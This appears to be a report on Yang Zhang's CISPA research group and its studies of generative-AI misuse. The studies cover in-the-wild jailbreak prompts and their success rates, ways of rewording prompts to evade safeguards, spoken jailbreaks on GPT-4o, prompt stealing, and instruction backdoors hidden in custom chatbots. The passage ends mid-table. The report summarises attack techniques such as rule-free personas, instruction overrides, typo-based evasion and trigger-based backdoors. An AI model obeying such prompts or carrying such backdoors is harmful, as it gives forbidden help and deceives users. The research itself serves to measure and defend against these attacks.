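# Yang Zhang's group at CISPA: measuring misuse of and attacks on generative AI

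## The research group and how it studies misuse

Computer scientist Yang Zhang leads a research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. The group studies the security of machine learning, and much of its recent work deals with generative AI: chatbots and text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Its members gather evidence of how people misuse these systems, build their own attacks to find weaknesses, and measure how well the makers' protections work.

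CISPA belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's network of large public research centres. The federal government pays 90 percent of its funding and the state of Saarland pays the rest, according to *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*, a parliamentary question from the Greens (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026). Zhang came to CISPA in January 2017, shortly after finishing his doctorate at the University of Luxembourg, as a postdoctoral researcher hosted by Michael Backes, the centre's founding director. He joined the faculty in 2020 and received tenure in May 2023. His *CV* (2026), last updated in January, lists three postdocs and seventeen doctoral students in the group.

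KPMG auditors concluded in September 2026 that CISPA had protected data and trade secrets poorly (Löw, *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor*, 2026), but they could neither confirm nor rule out that sensitive knowledge had leaked (Bundestag, *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor*, 2026). A day after the research minister presented those results, the Rhein-Zeitung reported that Backes was leaving (*Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa*, 2026). *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) quotes his reply that exchanging information in chosen collaborations is what science is for, and reports that the federal and Saarland governments are reorganising the centre. CISPA's website listed Zhang as tenured faculty in late August, a few weeks before these changes.

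### Where the research came from

The group's studies of generative AI combine two older lines of work. One attacks machine-learning models to find out what information they reveal. *ML-Leaks*, a 2019 paper by Zhang, Backes and others, dealt with membership inference, which means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. Later papers studied model stealing (copying a model by querying it) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later). The approach comes from computer security, where researchers give little weight to a claim that a system is safe until someone has seriously tried to break it.

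The other line of research is about people. Zhang's doctoral work was on social networks, and his early papers deal with friendships, locations and hashtags. By 2021 he had co-authored a study of anti-Chinese abuse on web communities during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a study of how hateful memes evolve followed in 2023. Memes here are images that people copy, alter and pass on, often with a caption. Zhang writes on his homepage that he sometimes takes part in the iDRAMA Lab, an international group of researchers who study harmful behaviour online.

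The 2022 paper *Why So Toxic?: Measuring and Triggering Toxic Behavior in Open-Domain Chatbots* combines the measurement work of social-media researchers with the methods of attackers. Within a year of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, the group had applied the same combination to jailbreaks and, in *Unsafe Diffusion*, to the unsafe images and hateful memes that text-to-image models can produce.

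The same few researchers worked on many of these papers. Xinyue Shen, a doctoral student in the group since October 2022, is first author of the jailbreak study and of work on prompt stealing, which means reconstructing a hidden prompt from the output it produced. Yiting Qu, now a postdoc in the group, leads much of the work on images. Backes co-authored most of the papers. Yun Shen, who worked at the data-storage company NetApp when the jailbreak study came out, contributed mainly to the attack papers, and Savvas Zannettou mainly to those about hate and memes.

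### Safeguards, jailbreaks and how to score an attack

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This stage does not teach it to refuse requests for help with fraud, so developers add that restraint afterwards, in two places.

Developers give the model itself further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer refusals when requests are dangerous, refusals become more common. A cheaper method is to train a model on the answers of another model that has already had this training. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Do Anything Now* that Vicuna, an open chatbot, acquired some resistance to harmful questions this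 way.

Safeguards can also be placed outside the model. Separate software checks the user's message before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything in a prohibited category. These filters and the model's training can fail independently, so a result about one may not apply to a product that has both.

Training of this kind makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee it. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a model answer a request that its safeguards would otherwise refuse. The user typically sends it together with the real question. Many such prompts ask the model to play a character with no rules, and *Do Anything Now* takes its title from the most famous of these characters. Researchers call a jailbreak prompt "in the wild" when they found it in real use on a forum, chat server or website rather than writing it themselves. The requests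 come from categories of use that the providers' usage policies prohibit, such as fraud or malware. Each prohibited category is called a forbidden scenario.

Before testing anything, security researchers state a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is a user with a chat window who sees only the replies, controls only their own messages and wants a forbidden answer. In an instruction backdoor, the attacker instead writes the instructions for a custom chatbot (a general model adapted with written directions) and hides a rule in them that alters the chatbot's answers when a certain feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The user is then the victim, so a filter that checks users for bad intentions doesn't check the attacker.

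The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Suppose a researcher uses one jailbreak prompt with 30 forbidden questions and asks each question five times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If the model answers in 120 of the 150 attempts, the ASR is 120/150, or 0.80. If the researcher repeats the 150 attempts without the jailbreak prompt and the model answers in 45, the baseline is 0.30, so the prompt raised the rate by 0.50.

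Those figures are invented, but the baseline matters in practice. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered forbidden questions at an average rate of 0.410 with no jailbreak at all. Anyone who quotes an ASR without its baseline credits the attack with answers the model would have given anyway.

Two other choices affect the measured success rate. One is what counts as success. In the jailbreak study, a reply had to answer the question, so an attempt failed if the question asked how to build something harmful and the model only explained what the thing was. A looser rule would have produced higher rates from the same replies. The other is whether to report an average or a maximum. If three prompts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, someone who picks a prompt at random can expect the average, 0.5. A determined attacker will look for the prompt that scores 0.9, so Shen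 and colleagues also report the best prompt's rate.

An ASR also gives every question the same weight. The jailbreak study took its 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, and they include legal opinions and financial advice as well as malware and physical harm. A high average across them shows that a model often broke its provider's rules, but the rates for individual scenarios are a better guide to how much damage the answers could do.

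### Two ways to study misuse

Much of the group's work on misuse consists of measurement studies and attack studies. In a measurement study, the researchers collect examples of how people already misuse models, sort them, and test them on models. In an attack study, they devise new attacks themselves.

The jailbreak study is a good example of how the group measures misuse. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, both jailbreaks and ordinary ones, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mostly on labels from users and sites. Because such labels can be wrong, three people independently checked a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement was 0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected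 by chance.

The researchers then compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by how many single-character edits it takes to turn one into the other, and used an algorithm to sort similar prompts into 131 groups. From each of the 11 largest groups they took five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of the 13 forbidden scenarios and reviewed the questions by hand. Pairing each of the 390 questions with each of the 55 prompts, and repeating each pair five times, gave 107,250 test items, which they used on six language models.

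A study like this can establish that people share working jailbreaks, where and for how long they do it, and whether a given prompt succeeds against a given version of a model. Without this evidence, a provider could dismiss jailbreaks as something only researchers bother with. But the collection shows what people post, which is a poor guide to what they use. Someone who copies a prompt from a website leaves no trace in the data, whether they run a scam with it or were only curious. The jailbreak prompts came from real users, but GPT-4 generated the forbidden questions, so the success rates don't directly measure how well the prompts work on real users' requests.

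Limited coverage is another weakness, and probably the hardest to fix. The researchers found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 largest results. Some Discord users in the data had asked others to keep their prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Users this careful presumably have places to talk that no directory lists, and the most capable misusers are the most likely to be there.

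In an attack study, the researchers first define a threat model that specifies the attacker. They then build an attack that this attacker could carry out and measure how often it works. If the attack has to stay hidden, they also need to check that the system behaves normally for everyone else, since people would stop using a custom chatbot that kept giving odd answers. Finally, they test defences against the attack.

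A single working attack refutes the claim that a system resists that kind of attacker, but a failed attack proves very little because a better one may exist. Success in a laboratory also does not show that anyone outside has tried the same attack. How widely a result applies depends heavily on how much power the researchers assume the attacker has. An attack that requires seeing the model's internal parameters has little direct bearing on a commercial chatbot whose owner keeps them secret. Results on defences need similar caution because the researchers choose which defences to test, usually against a fixed version of the attack, and a real attacker who learns of the defence can adapt.

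Each design partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, and the group sometimes uses both in one paper. After collecting and testing jailbreak prompts that people really use, Shen and colleagues changed a small share of the words in the most effective ones to see whether a newer OpenAI safeguard would still catch them. They tested this because rewording is an obvious next step for attackers.

### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

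The group publishes both kinds of study, and Zhang describes the lab as fully committed to open science. Much of its code is on GitHub, and a "curated selection" of its datasets is in public repositories, so some datasets may be held back. Publishing this material can also help people misuse AI. They can use a paper on a new attack as instructions, and a dataset of jailbreak prompts saves them from searching 14 sources. Publishing success rates adds to the problem because readers can see which prompts are worth trying.

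Shen and colleagues concede that measuring the risk inevitably discloses how a model can be made to produce harmful content, and that this may worry people. They argue that awareness matters more, because providers and other researchers can use the findings to build stronger safeguards and release models more responsibly. As precautions, they did not try to identify the people behind the accounts, reported results in aggregate, and left child sexual abuse out of the tested scenarios.

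The case for publishing is fairly strong for jailbreak prompts found in the wild. The prompts were already online, and whole communities were devoted to finding them, so the study published a tidier version of material that attackers already had and defenders mostly lacked. The case is weaker for an attack that the researchers invented, because the paper may be the first public description of it. Publication is then justified by a guess that somebody else would soon have found the attack, or that defenders will respond to the paper faster than attackers.

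In either case, the argument depends on defenders responding to what researchers report. The jailbreak study offers a small test, because Shen and colleagues list whom they informed: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; ZhipuAI, Databricks and LMSYS, which had released three of the other models tested; and FlowGPT, a website where users share prompts. They do not list Google, whose PaLM2 was also among the six models. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report, although they write elsewhere in the paper that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

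Only one of the five organisations acknowledged the disclosure, which is weak support for an argument that depends on informing them. But a company can act on a report without replying. The ChatGPT version that OpenAI released in November 2023 stopped most of the jailbreak prompts in the test, and Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. They offer no evidence that their disclosure prompted the change.

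## Jailbreak prompts shared online, and tests of text and voice chatbots

*Do Anything Now* covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared during ChatGPT's first year. An early version of the paper, from 2023, covered 6,387 prompts of all kinds, while the later version, the source of the figures here, covers 15,140. The group has since tested similar prompts on a voice chatbot and on newer text models.

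### Who shared the prompts, and where

Most people who posted jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Shen and colleagues found that 632 of the 803 accounts that posted one did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most prolific, on Discord, refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days, and soon targeted GPT-4 and Google's Bard as well as GPT-3.5.

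People also copied and altered each other's prompts, and the study's 131 groups of similar prompts reflect this. To form the groups, the researchers turned the edit counts into similarity scores and linked the pairs that scored above 0.5, which were only 0.457 percent of all possible pairs. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members have many more links to each other than chance would produce. The paper calls these groups of prompts communities. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140 groups, so the number depends little on the choice of algorithm.

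About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. The most widely spread of them gives the model a character with no rules and repeatedly stresses that it has none. Others combine several tricks, such as telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, claiming that the user has switched on a special mode with extra rights, or setting the whole conversation in a fictional world. The average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between length and success.

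Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62 percent of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75 percent. Shen and colleagues describe this as a general move from forums to prompt-sharing websites, but their data for two of the three websites end by June 2023. The autumn move they observed was therefore to a single website, FlowGPT, which contributed 405 of the jailbreak prompts overall.

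### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Each of the six models was tested on all 107,250 items. The table gives the ASR without a jailbreak prompt, the average ASR over all 55 prompts, and the ASR for the most effective prompt.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
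| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

Five prompts scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Obscure prompts did nearly as well as famous ones, so a provider that blocked only the best-known prompts would have missed many effective ones. The researchers drew 129 prompts at random from the smaller communities. These averaged 0.644 on GPT-3.5, and 16 scored above 0.95.

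The effect of jailbreak prompts differed sharply between scenarios, though. GPT-3.5 answered 0.967 of the questions on political lobbying without a jailbreak and 0.896 with one. Across lobbying, pornography, and legal, financial and health advice, the average was 0.78 both with and without a jailbreak, because the model was already breaking its provider's rules. In six other scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), the average rose from 0.09 to 0.60. The overall rise from 0.410 to 0.685 therefore understates the effect of jailbreak prompts on the more dangerous requests. Questions such as how to divide savings between retirement accounts also contribute substantially to the 0.685 average.

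### A safeguard that recognised the prompt

On OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average ASR of the 55 prompts was 0.103, down from 0.671 on the June version. The best prompt's ASR fell from 0.997 to 0.477. The rate without a jailbreak stayed at about 0.41, so asking a forbidden question plainly now worked much more often than adding a typical jailbreak prompt to it.

The prompts that had stopped working apparently failed because the model was reacting to the jailbreak text and not to the question. It still refused when Shen and colleagues combined them with harmless questions, such as a simple sum. This is an easy way to block prompts that circulate unchanged, but rewording can get around it. When the researchers put typos into 1, 5 and 10 percent of the words, the best prompt's ASR rose from 0.477 to 0.517, 0.778 and 0.857 respectively. Machine translation into Chinese and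 back raised it to 0.600. Beating a prompt's original score took fewer than ten rewordings on average. Three prompts from the smaller communities still scored above 0.8 without any rewording.

Some GPT-3.5 users did not get the November version. Developers can request a model by a general name, and OpenAI decides which version they get. In *JailbreakRadar*, a later study from Zhang's group, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the general name for GPT-3.5 referred to the June 2023 version until 16 February 2024, then switched directly to a version newer than November's. They repeated a set of attacks every two weeks for seven months and found that nearly all of them weakened on that date. GPT-4 changed little over the same period.

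Filters outside the model were less effective in the 2023 tests. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks answers for prohibited content, cut the average ASR on GPT-3.5 by 0.091. A filter from the OpenChatKit project, which checks the question and answer together, cut it by 0.030, and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which checks the question before the model sees it, cut it by 0.019. Against the most effective prompt, the OpenAI service cut the ASR by 0.431, but more than half of the attempts still succeeded. Shen and colleagues suspect that the filters recognise only the kinds of content in their training data, and so miss answers that give harmful advice in inoffensive language.

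### Speaking to GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that processes speech directly instead of first converting it to text. Within weeks, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether spoken jailbreaks worked on it in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*. Only the phone app offered the voice mode, so they ran the tests by hand. A laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone played synthetic speech, and two of the researchers judged each reply. They used 30 questions from the *Do Anything Now* set, five for each of six forbidden scenarios.

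GPT-4o answered seven of the 30 questions when asked without a jailbreak, an ASR of 0.233. With spoken versions of the five most effective text jailbreaks, the rate dropped to 0.033, or five answers in 150 attempts. This was partly because the prompts took 171 seconds to read out on average, and the model sometimes replied during a pause between sentences, before it had heard the question. More often it gave a short refusal, even when the question was harmless. Shen and colleagues infer that the voice mode has the same hidden safeguard as the November 2023 text model.

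They then wrote three attack prompts suited to speech. Each uses the three basic elements of a story: a fictional setting, a character for the model to play, and a plot, which is the forbidden question turned into a statement. The speaker introduces the setting and character, waits for a reply, and then supplies the plot. The prompts take about eight seconds to say and reached an average ASR of 0.778, ranging from 0.467 for pornography to 0.933 for fraud. For one prompt, they tested what each part contributed. The full version scored 0.733, a version without the character 0.467, and the plot alone 0.300. Saying the whole prompt at once scored 0.600. The prompt worked as well in Chinese as in English.

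The paper's headline result is a rise from 0.033 to 0.778, but 0.033 is the score of attacks that did worse than simply asking, which scored 0.233. The rise from 0.233 is still large, but the sample is small. The 0.778 represents 70 successes in 90 attempts, and each scenario has only five questions, so an extra technique that raised the pornography score from 0.400 to 0.600 gained just one more answer. The tests took ten days, and OpenAI updates GPT-4o continually, so the result describes the app in May 2024. The safeguard stopped long, familiar prompts but missed new ones of a couple of sentences, and that difference will probably persist.

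### Shared prompts compared with other attacks

*JailbreakRadar* compares the shared prompts with attacks invented by researchers. Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions in 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. They grouped the attacks by how they produce their prompts. For each type, the table shows the range of average ASRs without added defences and with eight external defences applied at once.

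| Type of attack | How it works | ASR | ASR with eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Uses prompts that people shared online | 0.43–0.62 | 0.00 |
| Obfuscation-based | Encodes, translates or disguises the question | 0.16–0.63 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Heuristic-based | Searches automatically for better versions, usually of existing jailbreaks | 0.58–0.87 | 0.00 |
| Feedback-based | Revises the prompt according to the model's responses or internal signals | 0.45–0.65 | 0.02–0.19 |
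| Fine-tuning-based | Trains another model to write jailbreaks | 0.34–0.56 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Generation-parameter-based | Keeps the question, varies the settings that control randomness | 0.68 | not given |

The human-based attacks are the three prompts with the most votes on a prompt-sharing website. On Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, they scored between 0.00 and 0.02. Both models answered 0.39 of the same questions when asked without a jailbreak prompt, so here too the jailbreak text seems to have triggered the refusals. Yet one of the three prompts scored 1.00 on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the test. A prompt that almost never works on some developers' models can therefore still work every time on another company's model, and an attacker can try it for free.

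Defences also depend on familiar text. Prompt-Guard, a small model from Meta that screens incoming prompts, cut the success rate of all three shared prompts to zero on its own. It also cut the success rates of the heuristic attacks, including the strongest attack in the study, to zero or nearly zero, because these attacks start from hand-written jailbreaks and keep much of their wording. It barely helped against TAP, a feedback-based attack that writes a new prompt for each question, lowering the ASR from 0.65 to 0.59. OpenAI's moderation service again made almost no difference to most attacks.

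The overall ranking of the attacks is less reliable than these contrasts. The researchers ran five of the 17 attacks only on the five smaller open models. For the generation-parameter attack, which came third, they collected 50 answers to every question and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, but they scored the other attacks on a single answer per prompt. Stacking eight defences stopped most attacks, but the study's two measures, ASR and the share of jailbreak prompts that get past a defence, don't cover how many harmless requests the stack would block.

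### What counts as a success

All these numbers depend on how the researchers decided whether an attack succeeded. With 107,250 answers per model, there were too many to label by hand, so *Do Anything Now* used ChatGLM, one of the six models under test. Given 15 worked examples, ChatGLM classified each response by whether it answered the question. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 89.8 percent of a 400-response sample. About 9 percent of the successes it reported were false, and it missed about 8 percent of the real ones. If those 400 responses are typical, these errors nearly cancel out in the overall average of 0.685. Comparisons between models are less reliable, particularly where ChatGLM was grading its own answers.

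A deeper objection is that an answer counted as a "yes" may be of very little use to an attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers commonly exaggerate how effective jailbreaks are. They criticise yes-or-no scoring and single out a question in the *Do Anything Now* set that asks for a cancer diagnosis from "these symptoms" without giving any. They nevertheless took about a tenth of their own 313 questions from that set. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as zero. It scores any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

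Souly and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success overstated the human score by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.012. They found that the gap arose partly because the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse, both on a model with no safety training and on multiple-choice questions put to GPT-4o.

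This only partly undermines *Do Anything Now*. The study counted only responses that actually answered the question, which is stricter than counting every response that wasn't a refusal, but its scoring can't distinguish a vague answer from a usable one. It is unknown how much the study overstates the harm, because Souly and colleagues did not test its ChatGLM scoring method. They also did not conclude that the models were safe. An attacker who could pick the best of their 37 jailbreaks for each question would have scored at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models.

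Zhang's group comes closest to answering this complaint with the scoring method in *JailbreakRadar*. GPT-4 Turbo counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response adds something to the question, gives the attacker what they wanted, and contains requested content. This method agreed with human labels on 94.84 percent of 640 responses, compared with 75.63 percent for matching refusal phrases. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the expertise to judge the quality of harmful answers, which was the main subject of the complaint.

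In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) independently tested six scoring methods on 730 responses with human labels. JADES, which splits a question into parts and scores each one, ranked first, although one of the two datasets came from the JADES paper. StrongREJECT ranked second, with 89.5 percent accuracy on the larger dataset, and the *JailbreakRadar* method agreed with the human labels noticeably less often. Mu replaced GPT-4 Turbo with a smaller judge model, so the *JailbreakRadar* method may do better in its original form.

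The method used to score answers can reverse an attack's ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated forbidden questions into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translated the answers back. This attack had the highest attack success rate of eight attacks, 96.0 percent, when scored by matching refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7 percent, when scored by a judge following StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the question.

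### What is known about newer models

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, and so is some of the reasoning behind them. StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks make models less capable, which was reassuring because a jailbroken model would then be little help to someone planning harm. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues also report that the best current attack on the filters around deployed models evades them almost every time, with almost no loss in the quality of the answers. If the pattern holds, a high ASR on a strong model is now better evidence of real danger than the same number was in 2023.

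An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1 percent, 90 attempts give about a 60 percent chance. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2, a small model from 2023, each of 50 forbidden questions 100 times without a jailbreak. By the StrongREJECT criteria, it gave a harmful answer at least once to half of them. That figure can't be assumed to hold for current commercial chatbots, but a single refusal is weak evidence that any model whose answers vary will keep refusing.

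Direct evidence about shared prompts is older. The newest model on which Chu and colleagues tried them was DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024. Today's leading chatbots probably refuse most of the 2023 prompts in their original wording, since a fixed, public text is among the easiest things to train against. Reworded versions may still work, and so may the originals on models whose developers have made less effort to block them. Shen and colleagues planned to update their collection twice a year. Testing an up-to-date version on current models would show how often such prompts still work.

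## Stolen prompts, backdoored instructions and misused custom chatbots

Prompts became worth stealing once people began to sell them. On PromptBase, an online marketplace, a seller shows a sample picture and charges a few dollars for the text that produced it. The buyer can then change the picture's subject and keep its style. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) estimated that the site's top 50 sellers had sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months, for roughly $187,000 in total.

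Prompts also define custom chatbots, which OpenAI calls GPTs. A builder writes instructions, perhaps uploads files or connects outside services, and publishes the result in OpenAI's GPT Store. Users see a name and a description but not the instructions. This protects the builder's work but also stops users from checking what the chatbot has been told to do.

### Recovering the prompt behind a picture

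The attacker in this study sees a sample picture and wants to get the prompt that produced it without paying. They can collect other people's prompts and pictures from public galleries, and can use the image model but not inspect its internals.

A typical prompt names a subject and then lists modifiers, short phrases that set the style. Shen and colleagues downloaded 250,000 prompts with their pictures from Lexica, a gallery of images made with the open model Stable Diffusion. After they removed duplicates and unusable items, 61,467 pairs remained. They split each prompt at the commas and treated the first part as the subject. The average prompt had 11 modifiers, and the subject took up less than a quarter of the text. People reuse popular modifiers heavily, and only 7,672 of the 77,616 different modifiers appeared more than ten times. An attacker can therefore recover much of a picture's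 style by choosing from a fixed list.

Their attack, PromptStealer, uses two models. The first, a caption generator, writes the prompt's subject. Shen and colleagues trained it further on the Lexica subjects, because ordinary captioning models write "a dog" where a prompt would name the breed. The second, a multi-label classifier, which can assign many labels to one picture, gives each of the 7,672 modifiers a score from 0 to 1. The attack adds the modifiers that score above 0.6 to the subject.

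One picture in the paper came from a prompt with the subject "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest" and modifiers including "fantasy" and "diffuse lighting". Suppose the prompt had four modifiers. The caption generator might return "a treehouse in a forest", and the classifier might score "fantasy" at 0.90, "diffuse lighting" at 0.70, "sharp focus" at 0.65 and everything else below 0.6. If "sharp focus" was not in the original prompt, the attack has found two of the four modifiers and added a wrong one. Modifier similarity is the number of shared modifiers divided by the number that appear in either prompt, here 2/5, or 0.40. The thief can now replace the treehouse with another subject, such as a lighthouse, and keep some of the style.

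The real average was close to that invented example. The table compares PromptStealer with two captioning models and CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that keeps adding modifiers as long as they improve the match with the picture.

| Method | Similarity of meaning | Modifier similarity | Image similarity | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning model | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
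| Captioning model trained on Lexica | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| PromptStealer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

Image similarity is weak evidence that an attack has recovered the prompt. CLIP Interrogator found almost none of the modifiers but came within 0.03 of PromptStealer on image similarity. The human ratings separate the methods better, but they come from only two people and ten target pictures. Modifier similarity is a strict measure, since "digital art" and "digital painting" count as a complete mismatch.

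The test closest to real theft used ten prompts from two marketplaces. Modifier similarity fell to 0.22, and the image score of 0.83 only matched the captioning model trained on Lexica. The raters still judged PromptStealer's pictures closest to the originals, scoring them 4.05 against 3.40 for the next best method. The researchers also tried the attack on Midjourney and DALL-E 2, but with only a couple of pictures each. It picked up some modifiers but couldn't reliably identify the artists named in the prompts.

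Shen and colleagues also built a defence, PromptShield. It makes tiny changes to the sample picture so that the attacker's classifier no longer detects artists' names, which strongly affect style. Similarity on artist modifiers dropped from 0.49 to 0.06, and the human rating fell from 4.45 to 1.85. The researchers acknowledge two problems. Calculating the changes requires full access to the attacker's classifier, which a real seller wouldn't have, and changes calculated against CLIP Interrogator did not work well against PromptStealer. An attacker can also weaken the defence by retraining the classifier on protected pictures.

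PromptBase responded to their report by giving sellers a tool for watermarking sample pictures. The tool may not help much, because a later attack by other researchers, presented in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), resisted text watermarks. The attack generates modifiers for each picture instead of relying only on a fixed list, and it beat earlier methods on real-world prompts.

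Other researchers doubt that these attacks work as well as reported. In *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues argue that the usual similarity scores ignore how much each modifier matters. When they measured that, existing attacks did worse, especially at recovering the parts of a prompt that contribute most to the picture. This criticism applies to the scores in the table, because modifier similarity gives "8k" the same weight as an artist's name. But Deng and colleagues don't conclude that prompts are safe, and their own attack outperformed the earlier ones.

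### Stealing the text prompts people really use

*PRSA* (2024), a paper on prompt stealing, distinguishes two ways an attacker can obtain a text prompt. Prompt leaking means getting a chatbot to reveal its instructions, while prompt stealing means working out the prompt using only an answer it produced.

Researchers had tested prompt stealing mostly on prompts written for research. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 421 ordinary prompts from the collection that Zhang's group had gathered for its jailbreak study. Prompts in that collection average 77 words, compared with 14 in Alpaca, a common research dataset.

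The simplest attack they tested asks a language model what prompt would lead to a given answer. Their own version, T-GPS, revises that first guess over six rounds. In each round, the model answers the guessed prompt, describes how its answer differs from the target answer, and rewrites the prompt to reduce the difference. T-GPS keeps the four best candidates each round and costs about 30 cents per stolen prompt.

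Tan and colleagues used METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 that allows for synonyms, to compare wording. The table shows how closely each attack reproduced the original prompt and the answer to it.

| Attack | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest attack | 0.157 | 0.310 |
| Best existing attack (PRSA) | 0.207 | 0.323 |
| T-GPS with GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | 0.440 |
| T-GPS with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.260 | 0.586 |

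Scores are higher on measures of meaning, but these measures barely distinguish the attacks. On one, T-GPS scored 0.80 for prompts and the simplest attack scored 0.78.

The stronger model reproduced the answer much better but recovered the prompt only slightly better. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker not knowing how general the original prompt was. One prompt in their data asked for an innovative university course on any topic, and the chatbot proposed a course on the future of work. The stolen prompt asked for that particular course, so it reproduces the answer well but is useless to someone who wants ideas for other courses.

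The thief already has the answer, and a prompt is worth buying mainly because it works on new subjects, so the weaker column of the table is the relevant one. The selection of prompts probably also favoured the attacks. Tan and colleagues left out prompts longer than their answers, because such answers might not contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. They also left out fill-in-the-blank templates, which are a natural thing to sell. Stealing text prompts therefore looks like a limited threat to sellers, except where the prompt is so specific that the answer repeats most of it.

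### Backdoors written in plain language

The person who writes a prompt can also be the attacker. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a builder who supplies a custom chatbot to another company, which connects it to its own software. The first author is Rui Zhang of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and Yang Zhang is a co-author. Earlier backdoors required tampering with a model's training, but this builder hides a rule in the chatbot's instructions and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

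Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger for the attacker's chosen answer:

- **Word:** the trigger is a particular word in the input.
- **Syntax:** the trigger is a grammatical structure, so no single word looks out of place.
- **Semantic:** the trigger is the topic. A chatbot that rates news as positive or negative could, for example, rate everything about one subject as negative.

With the first two, someone has to put the trigger into the text. If the chatbot were a spam filter, a spammer could do this by writing messages that contain the trigger. Nobody has to insert a semantic trigger, because ordinary text on the topic activates it.

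The researchers tested six models on five sets of texts: sentences to rate as positive or negative, text messages to check for spam, and news stories, encyclopedia entries and product reviews to sort by category. For the semantic attack, the models always judged whether a text was positive or negative. The table gives the range of ASRs for the strongest and one of the weakest models, along with GPT-4's largest loss of accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

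| Trigger | ASR, GPT-4 | Largest accuracy loss, GPT-4 | ASR, Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.966–1.000 | 0.033 | 0.560–1.000 |
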